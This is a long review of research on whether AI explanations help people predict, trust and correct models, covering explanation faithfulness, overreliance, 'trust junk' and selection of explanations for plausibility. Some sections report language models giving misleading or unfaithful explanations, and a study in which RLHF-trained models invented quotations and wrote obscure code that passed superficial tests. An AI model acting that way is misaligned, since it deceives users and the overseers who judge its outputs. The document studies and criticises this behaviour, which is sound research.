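Predicting a model may be too hard after a handful of examples, so Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, added a task that needs only partial understanding. Their 173 crowdworkers read hotel reviews that a classifier had labelled genuine or fake. For each review, they first guessed the label, then had three minutes to edit the text to make the classifier less confident in it, while its confidence updated on the screen. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but could not alter the experience the guest described. People are right only about 60% of the time when telling real reviews from fake ones, so the participants had few preconceptions to rely on.

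Hase and Bansal's students had trouble remembering what they learned from the explanations, so Arora and colleagues put a test review after every two training reviews. Participants saw explanations only during training, and a control group for each classifier never saw any.

The explanations did not improve anyone's guesses. Accuracy lay between 53% and 61% in every group, and no group did significantly better than its control. The editing task did separate the explanations. The table gives the average drop in the classifier's confidence, in percentage points:

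| Classifier | Explanation during training | Drop in training | Drop in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear | The classifier's own word weights | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT | Word weights from a linear imitation | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT | The same weights and a list of 40 cue words | 29.9 | 23.6 |

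The linear classifier adds up a weight for each word, so its weights describe it exactly. The weights helped participants a great deal while on screen, but the advantage shrank to about 3 points in the test. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant, although the interval they report runs from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

For BERT, neither LIME nor Integrated Gradients helped in the test. People did pay attention to the highlights. With LIME, 67% of first substitutions changed a word in the top fifth by importance, but those edits didn't lower BERT's confidence much.

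Participants manipulated BERT more successfully when they were given a description of a different model. The researchers trained a linear classifier to copy BERT's outputs on 13,700 additional reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88% of them. They showed participants the 20 words that counted most towards each label. This list probably helped because it also applies to the next review, whereas LIME and Integrated Gradients explain one review at a time. Yet participants who saw the list guessed BERT's labels no better than the control group (56% against 57%). Someone who knows a few words that push a model towards "genuine" can manipulate it without being able to work out how all the words in a review add up.

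### How correct an explanation has to be

Nobody knew how faithful most of these explanations were. In the line-chart experiment mentioned earlier, Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating the AI, which let them set how correct each explanation was.

Each chart combined a random wiggly line with either a peak, which meant class A, or a valley, which meant class B. The random line had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so nobody could find the decisive one just by looking. A heatmap marked its position. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the decisive region. The heatmap stayed in view during the test, but it didn't reveal the class because it marked only the position of the shape and not whether it was a peak or a valley.

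The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, practised on 20 charts with feedback and then classified 20 more without it. Guessing would score 50%. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
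| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower when the heatmaps were much less correct. It was 14.6 points lower at 70% correctness than at 100%, and 16.5 points lower at 55%. It also fell by a significant 8.1 points between 85% and 70%. The result for the step from 100% to 85% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, but the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

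When the explanations' correctness dropped from 70% to 55%, participants' accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. The researchers could rule out a fall of 10 points or more, which would mean two extra mistakes in 20. They interpret this as evidence of a threshold, somewhere above 70%, below which further errors in the explanation make little difference. A simpler interpretation is that accuracy could hardly fall further, because participants were already within 5 points of guessing at 70% correctness.

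With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants scored 80% or more, while many others stayed close to 50%. In the two groups with the least correct heatmaps, nobody scored above 75%. So the errors lowered the average mostly by stopping some people from working out what to do, rather than by making everyone slightly worse. Only 12 of the 23 high scorers could describe the right pattern.

People's sense that they understood the AI fell much less than their accuracy. In the 55% group, which did barely better than guessing, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the fully correct group. Every group saw some kind of heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether the worst heatmaps were merely useless or distracted people from something they might have noticed.

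Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods may plausibly differ by about the size of the inconclusive step. Anyone choosing between two such methods therefore can't yet tell whether users would benefit from the better one.

### Language models that explain themselves

Language models can explain their own answers in writing, and several studies in 2026 tested whether these explanations help an observer predict the models' behavior. In most of these studies, the observers were other language models.

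Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar case from the same dataset, which differed in at most two features, such as age. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The study used 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets. To compare models that are easy to predict with models that are hard to predict, the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

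$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

This normalized simulatability gain is 1 if explanations let observers predict perfectly, 0 if they don't help and negative if they mislead. Explanations from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalized gain of 0.35. Explanations from all 18 models helped, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain.

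The observers may have learned about the task rather than the model. To check, Mayne and colleagues swapped each explanation for one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. About nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the first one's reasoning, though the researchers may be right to conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

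*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found similar results with questions about Wikipedia passages. The observer, GPT-5-mini, improved its predictions by 18 to 24 points when it saw reasoning that a model wrote before answering, but by only 3 to 4 points when it saw a justification written afterwards. Reasoning by Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama 3 by 24 points and of other models by 18, so most of what it conveyed was about the passage rather than about Llama 3. Naming the most influential sentence helped by 10 to 17 points, but naming the most influential word, which is closest to what a moderator sees in a highlighted post, made almost no difference.

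Averages also hide explanations that mislead readers. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, all five observers predicted the model's behavior wrongly for 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a "principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices spare the women, which readers could not have predicted from the explanation.

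Explanations did worse on less orderly tasks. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unusual behaviours from models' responses to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers a short program could return. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the program's parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Observers had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour.

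Explanations from the two models tested this way, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, did not help any of five observer models. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the new explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this result differs from the more positive one because the tasks differ. A patient's record has a few named features that an explanation can mention, while an odd mistake in a long conversation could have almost any cause. They cite a similar contrast for the training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which gained 35 points on questions with planted hints but 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

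There is less evidence from people, and it is less encouraging. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to related ones. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct guesses out of 700. Their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Some participants guessed correctly at first, then switched to a wrong answer because of a persuasive detail in the explanation.

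Hong and Roth also gave this kind of test to two language models, which gained about 15 and 31 points on average. On the questions that people had answered, a model made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' gains are therefore poor evidence of how much people would gain.

### Predicting a model without knowing when it is wrong

Even someone who can predict a model perfectly may not know when to trust it. Predicting the model requires knowing only the model, $g$, but finding its errors also requires knowing the true labels, $f$. A moderator who knows that a classifier flags every post containing the word "black", and who can recognise hate speech herself, can tell where the classifier will go wrong. But people often use a model because they don't know $f$. Arora and colleagues' participants learned which words made BERT less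 sure that a review was fake, but they couldn't tell from this whether the reviewer had ever stayed at the hotel.

The experiment with line charts could not distinguish knowledge of the model from knowledge of the task, because the simulated AI was always correct. Baer and colleagues point out that with a real model, an explanation can be "right about the model and wrong about the task". They propose varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, to see whether people notice when an accurate explanation reveals bad reasoning.

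Predicting a model's output is useful to a developer who wants to know how the model will treat untested inputs. A moderator can usually see the output already, so predicting it is only a proxy for her actual task, and success at it may not carry over to her decisions. Suppose a classifier flags 100 posts and 40 of them are harmless. A moderator who could predict the classifier perfectly would know that it would flag all 100, but she would still have to read them to find the 40 harmless ones.

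## How explanations persuade people when the model is wrong

The moderator with 100 flagged posts, 40 of them harmless, must decide whether to follow the classifier's recommendation on each one. Researchers use "reliance" to mean following a model's advice. Overreliance is following the advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

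Explanations are supposed to help with this. If the highlighted words are a poor reason to delete a post, the moderator should become suspicious of the flag. But an explanation can also reassure her about a flag that she would otherwise have questioned. To detect this, researchers have to count right and wrong advice separately. The table shows invented results for two equally skilled moderators who each work through the 100 posts, one of them with explanations:

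| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right flag (deletes a hateful post) | 45 | 55 |
| Rejects a right flag (keeps a hateful post) | 15 | 5 |
| Accepts a wrong flag (deletes a harmless post) | 15 | 25 |
| Rejects a wrong flag (keeps a harmless post) | 25 | 15 |
| **Agrees with the classifier** | 60 | 80 |
| **Decides correctly** | 70 | 70 |

A researcher who measured only accuracy would find no effect, since both moderators make 70 correct decisions. One who measured only agreement would see it rise from 60 to 80 and might report that explanations build trust. Neither would notice that the second moderator removed ten more hateful posts but also ten more harmless ones, a trade-off that a platform might accept if it knew about it.

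A person and a model achieve complementary performance when they do better together than either does alone:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{team}} > \max(\text{Acc}_{\text{person}}, \text{Acc}_{\text{model}})$$

The classifier alone would delete every post and be correct on 60 of them. If a moderator alone would be correct on 65, both moderators in the table pass this test, even though they make quite different mistakes.

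### When people and the model are equally good

By 2020, several studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in all of these studies the model alone was more accurate than the people it was helping, whether or not they saw explanations. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other.

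The researchers recruited 1,626 crowdworkers and assigned about 100 who passed a screening to each condition. Some participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive. Others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. One group worked alone, and another saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. Some explanations covered only the recommended answer, some covered the two most likely answers, and some added the second answer only when the model was unsure. For the reviews, the explanations were words highlighted by LIME or a researcher. For the LSAT, they were short arguments written by a researcher.

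On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which is complementary performance. When they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, they were right 88% of the time. No kind of explanation was significantly better than showing only the recommendation and its confidence on any of the three tasks.

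Although the averages were flat, explaining the recommended answer on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They accepted more of its advice in both cases. The evidence about wrong advice is limited, though, because the model was wrong on only 8 of the beer reviews and 7 of the LSAT questions.

On the book reviews, however, when the model was wrong, people who saw the explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only the confidence. Most of these errors were easy to spot. Participants also learned after every review whether they had decided correctly, whereas a moderator rarely gets feedback that quickly. One participant reported ignoring the model after being misled by it twice.

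Participants also preferred explanations that didn't help them. On the beer reviews, 53% found a researcher's highlights useful, compared with 38% for LIME's, but their decisions were no better. When Bansal and colleagues asked people how they had used the model, only 17 (about 5%) of those whose answers they analysed said they had checked its reasoning against the explanation.

### Leaving out the unfair part

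An explanation can also persuade by omission. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use when it advises judges on bail. The students overwhelmingly rejected race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted.

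The model was a list of if-then rules, so people could read it directly. The researchers also wrote three explanations of it, each a simpler-looking list of rules that gave the same output as the model for 97% to 99% of defendants. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one explanation, and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Would deploy the model |
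|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of the four | 70% |
| An explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is too wide to be due to chance. The explanations persuaded students even though they knew that these described correlations rather than causes.

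Such an explanation can match the model's outputs because other facts about a defendant indirectly reveal race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this for the extreme case in which a permitted feature and a forbidden one always have the same value. A rule about the permitted feature can then reproduce every output of a model that uses only the forbidden one, so comparing the explanation with the model's outputs would not show that it is misleading. Letting people ask questions, such as how the model treats defendants of different races, did seem to help. Only one of six students who could do this trusted the model.

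### Placebos and "trust junk"

The law students at least read about factors that matter in bail decisions, whereas a placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. The idea comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people often agree to a small request if it comes with a reason, even an empty one.

*Beyond Satisfaction* summarises several attempts to repeat this with AI systems. In one, placebo explanations raised trust in a system that recommended healthy choices as much as real explanations did. In another, they made people agree with an AI classifier considerably more often than no explanation did. But in a third, placebos raised trust only when readers thought the explanations came from a person. In a fourth, people who saw meaningless heatmaps differed in their confidence from people who saw meaningful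 ones, so people can sometimes tell the difference.

The paper's own experiment suggests that people may not report it when an explanation adds nothing new. Its 189 participants learned at what age people should start claiming US Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, they saw the best answer. A third of them also got an explanation of why it was best, and another third got a placebo explanation that added no new information. In ten test cases without help, the group with real explanations made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group, but the two groups were equally satisfied with their explanations. The answers in the practice cases were always correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether a placebo makes people accept bad advice.

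*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tests the effect of trust junk, which is material in an explanation that makes a model look more trustworthy without helping anyone judge it. The model in the study predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Because few candidates fail, it was still right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicts a pass for everyone (94.8%).

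Participants saw eight candidates with the model's predictions and said whether each would pass. There were three conditions:

- **Baseline** (28 people): the candidate's profile, the prediction, and a note on which university had developed the model.
- **Model** (27 people): the same, plus statistics on the model's accuracy.
- **Everything** (28 people): all of this, plus charts of how the candidate compared with others and short profiles of similar candidates.

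All the added information was correct, but some of it was selective. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results rather than the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

People in the Everything condition agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two. They also reported more trust in it than the Baseline group did (25.3 against 16.8 on the study's scale). The Baseline group rated the model's fairness with respect to race at 3.9 on average on a seven-point scale, while both other groups averaged 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. In the Baseline group, 12 of the 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender in their written comments, more than in either of the groups that were shown more, but nobody in any group worked out the model's rule.

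Correll and colleagues also report more overreliance in the Everything condition. They measured it as the share of a participant's mistakes that came from following the model, which was 89.3% in that condition and 75.3% in the others. But this share can rise even if people accept no more wrong advice, as long as they reject correct advice less often. The higher agreement with a plainly discriminatory model is the stronger result, although it comes from small groups and a model designed to be extreme.

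More information can also reduce trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied programs that act on explicit beliefs and goals, and found that people who received full explanations trusted the system less than people who received none. The researchers suspect that the explanations were too long or complex. Because the system was trustworthy, the explanations led people to trust it less than they should have.

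### Written reasons for wrong answers

A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any claim. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured how much more persuasive a wrong verdict is when it comes with such a reason. Their 589 American participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early large language model.

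Wrong verdicts without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. The verdict alone therefore accounted for about 70% of the total change in belief, and the explanation accounted for the rest.

Danry and colleagues also found that misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. This difference could come from the limits of the rating scale rather than from false reasons being more convincing. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a misleading one. The team also hadn't registered this comparison in advance.

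*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that misleading reasons were about 0.35 points less effective on false headlines when they did not logically support the verdict. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, easier to mislead. There is also some reason to doubt the researchers' fact-checking in that version, because one of the trivia questions, which are separate from the headlines, labels as deceptive the true explanation that an aeroplane's black box is bright orange.

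In the headline study, the researchers decided which verdicts were wrong and selected the best of GPT-3's reasons for them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) looked at a more ordinary kind of advice. Its 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out, using records of their grades, finances and family background. They entered a prediction, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw no explanation, and the rest saw which facts had most influenced the AI's prediction, as highlights in the student's record, as a bar chart or as text.

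When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Written explanations seemed to remove that ability in people with no experience of AI, who switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. People with experience switched 51% and 37% of the time. The text contained the same information as the bar charts and highlights, so its form must account for at least part of the difference.

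Many participants had barely read the explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the people shown it missed the instruction. But the AI had agreed with their first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read on. The study was designed to answer other questions, and the researchers took up these ones only after seeing the data, so the differences between subgroups still need to be tested in a study designed for that purpose.

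*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied more than 200 people and found that participants trusted wrong answers with misleading explanations almost as much as right answers with ordinary ones.

### Keeping whatever people approve of

Developers can end up with persuasive but inaccurate explanations without anyone trying to mislead. For example, the classifier discussed earlier flags the "filthy parasites" post only because of the word "immigrants". Most moderators will prefer an explanation that highlights the insult to one that highlights "immigrants", because the insult is a better reason to delete the post. If a developer keeps the explanation method that people prefer, or trains a model to produce explanations that people prefer, the developer loses the accurate explanation.

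This happens even if the moderators answer honestly. Selecting explanations by approval favors whatever raises approval, so it favors accuracy only as far as raters can detect it.

Researchers do choose methods this way. Bansal and colleagues used LIME with their model because human judges had ranked that combination highest among the systems they tried. Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately built the preference into their algorithm, which credited an explanation for each feature the law students wanted to see, whether or not the model used it.

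Most developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. The best-known experiment on training for approval is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which studied answers and the arguments for them. It tested whether RLHF makes a model right more often or only more convincing.

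In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote computer programs. The researchers trained one version of the story model on judgements of similar arguments and another on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements of programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled how people checked the code. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

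| Task and training signal | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. The story models learned to invent quotations and statistics that sounded relevant, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests people tried. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself. Those models improved at the tasks and, when wrong, misled people much less often.

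This evidence has since weakened. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the scoring model for the story questions never saw the story. The model answering the questions saw only the beginning, which in 86% to 88% of cases was not enough to find the right answer. Because it could not learn to answer correctly, it could raise its score only by making its answers sound correct.

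Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on general preferences with the full stories, a newer language model and written reasoning before each answer. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people. They accept that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they argue that the experiment shows little about how strong the effect is in normal training.

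Their correction suggests that selection for approval is dangerous when raters cannot check what they are rating. Training for approval made the model more accurate when the story was available, but only more persuasive when it was not. People who rate explanations of a neural network are closer to the second situation, because they cannot look inside the network to check. This is an argument by analogy, since none of these experiments trained an explanation method on approval and then measured its faithfulness.

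### If the model is usually right

But if a model is right more often than the people it advises, an explanation that gets them to follow it more will improve their decisions on average, even if the explanation is empty. Bansal and colleagues list a study in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. If the explanations had persuaded people to follow the model every time, their accuracy would have risen by about another 12 percentage points.

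If an explanation persuades people to accept every model output, their decisions are exactly as accurate as the model's, so the organisation gains no accuracy by involving them. It may still employ them because the law or ethics requires a human decision, as in medicine. In that case, an explanation that only makes a doctor more compliant defeats the purpose of having her there.

High average accuracy can also hide a more important pattern. The bar exam model was right 93.7% of the time and still predicted that every Black man would fail. A reviewer who always followed it would have a good record but would miss the pattern they were there to notice.

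Even for plain accuracy, how often the model is right overall is the wrong number to look at. An explanation changes the outcome only when the person would otherwise have overruled the model. Let $q$ be the share of those cases in which the model is right. If an explanation talks people out of $n$ of these objections, chosen at random, the expected change in the number of correct decisions is

$$n\,(2q - 1)$$

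This is positive only if $q$ is above one half. In the table at the start of this section, the classifier is correct on 60 of its 100 flags. The moderator without explanations overrules it 40 times, and the classifier is correct in only 15 of those cases, so $q$ is 0.375. Talking her out of 20 randomly chosen objections would result in about five fewer correct decisions, even though the classifier is usually right.

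In the study of university dropouts, the switching rates imply that the AI was right in about 64% of disagreements, compared with 73% of all cases. Persuading participants to switch could therefore make them more accurate, and their accuracy did rise from 65.5% to 72.3%, though this was still no better than the AI alone. More skilled people are right more often when they disagree with the model, so persuasive explanations do the most harm to the people best able to correct it.

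## The argument against using human agreement as the standard

Explanations can make people agree with a model more often without helping them tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023 preprint, revised 2025), Jin, Li and Hamarneh conclude that researchers should stop choosing explanation methods for their plausibility or training them to be plausible. Their argument covers explanations that people use to make decisions, find faults in a model or discover new knowledge.

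The argument combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that human rationales are not the ground truth for a model's reasoning, so they don't settle whether an explanation is correct. The other is that choosing explanations because they seem plausible misleads the people who use them.

Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that a human rationale shows what a model should have relied on, which may differ from what it did. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) likewise argues that human prior knowledge is independent of the model, which may recognise objects by their texture or rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

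Most classifiers aren't fully independent of people, because they learn from labels that people supplied. Jin, Li and Hamarneh reply that no model fully captures its training data or the knowledge behind it, so its reasons will differ from people's in some cases. That is enough to show that human rationales cannot define the correct explanation. Agreement can still be informative, since a plausible explanation is more likely to be accurate if the model has mostly learned the cues that people use, but checking whether it has requires testing the model.

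The claim that plausible explanations mislead people is about how people behave. A plausible explanation harms a moderator's decision about a flagged post only if the flag is wrong, the explanation sways her and she would have decided correctly without it. A faithful explanation can also do this. Suppose a user writes "Calling immigrants filthy parasites is disgusting". The classifier flags the post because of the words "filthy parasites", and the explanation highlights them. The explanation is accurate and looks like a good reason to delete the post, but the post is harmless. Jin, Li and Hamarneh call any plausible explanation of a wrong output misleading, so their definition includes this case. Choosing explanation methods for faithfulness instead of plausibility would therefore not remove all misleading explanations.

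### Eight reasons for using plausibility

The paper lists eight reasons for treating plausibility as a measure of good explanations and argues against each. Two of them treat human explanations as the example to follow. One is that people judge each other's explanations by how reasonable they sound, and the other is that developers design AI explanations to imitate human ones.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue that when a colleague gives a reason for her decision, people assume that the reason played a part in it and that a bad decision will tend to come with a bad reason. Neither assumption is justified for an AI explanation until someone has tested it. They also compare explanations to peer reviewers and opposition parties, whose job is to find faults. Rewarding a reviewer for making a paper look good would defeat the purpose of the review. This comparison presupposes that explanations exist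 mainly to expose errors, as does much of the paper's argument.

Plausible explanations might also be a sign of better predictions. According to Jin, Li and Hamarneh, this is true only if explanations become less plausible when the model is wrong, and selecting for plausibility across all outputs does not ensure that they do.

Another argument for plausible explanations is that they show a model has learned the features people use. The paper responds by distinguishing between changing the model and changing how it is presented. Training a model to rely on features that people consider relevant may make its explanations more plausible because the model has improved, whereas switching to a more plausible explanation method leaves the model unchanged. The distinction is sound but can be hard to apply. The HateXplain team changed the model itself by training it on annotators' marks, yet its highlights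 came to resemble the marks without becoming more faithful.

The answer on transparency is weaker. Jin, Li and Hamarneh use a causal diagram to argue that plausibility cannot indicate faithfulness, because the two scores are independent once the explanation is given. Plausibility compares the explanation with a human rationale, and faithfulness compares it with the model. But two thermometers in the same room are also independent once the temperature is given, and each is still a good guide to the other. Experiments are needed to show whether plausible explanations tend to be faithful. In the ERASER comparison, the more plausible of two methods was the less faithful one on five of seven datasets, which is better evidence than the diagram.

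Jin, Li and Hamarneh also reject the argument that plausible explanations build trust in a system, though they accept that such explanations raise trust in individual outputs. They draw on a theory that trust between people deepens as they become more predictable to each other. They argue that explanations should therefore lower a user's trust in doubtful outputs, so that she learns when the system fails. If she instead discovers that convincing explanations came with errors, she may stop trusting the system altogether. The prediction is reasonable, but the paper has no data on how trust changes over time.

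Jin, Li and Hamarneh partly accept one reason for using human agreement, which is understandability. Other researchers, discussed below, give it much more weight. The remaining reason is that plausible explanations help people and models make better decisions together. The three researchers respond to it with two theorems.

### What the theorems say

In the paper's model of a decision, a person sees the AI's answer and its explanation, then accepts or rejects the answer. If she rejects it, she decides for herself and may still reach the same answer. Let $h$ be the person's accuracy when working alone, $m$ the AI's and $t$ the team's. Let $a_i$ be the probability that she accepts the answer on case $i$, which depends on how plausible the explanation is.

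The first theorem concerns explanations whose plausibility has nothing to do with whether the model is right. It states that the team then cannot beat the better of its two members:

$$t \le \max(h, m)$$

To derive this, consider what can happen on case $i$. With probability $a_i$ the person accepts, and the answer is right with probability $m$. With probability $1 - a_i$ she rejects, and her own answer is right with probability $h$. The chance of a correct decision is

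$$t_i = a_i m + (1 - a_i)h$$

Averaging over all cases, with $\bar{a}$ as the average acceptance rate, gives

$$t = \bar{a}\,m + (1 - \bar{a})\,h$$

This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it lies between them. If the model is right 80% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time, and the person accepts the model's answer 90% of the time, the team is right 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 79% of the time. More persuasive explanations could bring the team closer to 80% but never above it.

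Now suppose that acceptance tracks correctness. The person accepts a share $a_r$ of right answers and a smaller share $a_w$ of wrong ones, and team accuracy becomes

$$t = m\,a_r + h\,\big[m(1 - a_r) + (1 - m)(1 - a_w)\big]$$

If she accepts 95% of the model's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, she adopts a right answer in 76% of cases. She rejects the model's answer in 14% of cases, including 4% where it was right and 10% where it was wrong. If her own accuracy is 70% in both of these groups, she gets a further 9.8% of cases right, and the team reaches about 86%. She accepts 86% of the model's answers, down from 90%, so the improvement comes from choosing better which ones to reject.

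The second theorem states how well acceptance has to track correctness. When the model is more accurate than the person, the team beats both if

$$a_r > \frac{h(1-m)}{m(1-h)}\,a_w + \frac{m-h}{m(1-h)}$$

In the example, someone who accepts half of the wrong answers must accept more than 71% of the right ones, and someone who accepts 90% of the wrong answers must accept more than 94%. When the person is at least as accurate as the model, the last term disappears. In both cases $a_r$ has to be larger than $a_w$, so explanations need to be more convincing when the model is right.

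### A limit on the team is not a loss

Neither theorem shows that plausible explanations make decisions worse. In the paper's opening example, a model is right 90% of the time, and a more plausible explanation method leads doctors to accept its output in an extra 5% of cases. One in ten of those outputs is wrong, so doctors accept a wrong output in an extra 0.5% of cases and a right one in an extra 4.5%. If the doctors alone would be right 80% of the time, the paper's formula implies that the more plausible method still raises their average accuracy by 0.05 × (90% − 80%), or half a percentage point.

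Jin, Li and Hamarneh reject trading honesty and users' autonomy for performance. They compare ethics and performance to a car's brake and engine, and argue that honesty and autonomy are preconditions for better performance. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. It lists five uses of human explanations: learning, checking what the explainer believes, correcting those beliefs, assigning blame and persuading. Only persuasion works just as well when the explanation misdescribes the reasoning behind a decision. This is a strong moral argument against deceiving users, but the theorems don't prove it.

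### People who know what they are good at

The first theorem also relies on an assumption that its wording doesn't make obvious. The proof in the paper's appendix sets the person's accuracy at $h$ whenever she rejects the model's advice. Since $h$ is her average accuracy over all cases, this assumes she is no better on the cases she decides herself than on the ones she leaves to the model. The proof also assumes that she accepts or rejects advice only because of the explanation, but real people often ignore advice because they are sure of their own answer.

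Suppose a moderator is sure about half of her cases and right on 95% of them. On the other half she is right only 45% of the time, which makes her overall accuracy 70%, as before. The model is right on 80% of each half. If she decides the cases she is sure of and follows the model on the rest, the team's accuracy is

$$t = 0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.80 = 0.875$$

This is better than the moderator's 70% and the model's 80%, even if the explanations are random highlighting. She accepts half of the model's right answers and half of its wrong ones, so her acceptance does not depend on whether an answer is correct.

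| How the person uses the model | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Own accuracy where she rejects | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts most answers regardless | 90% | 90% | 70% | 79% |
| Can often tell when the model is wrong | 95% | 50% | 70% | 86% |
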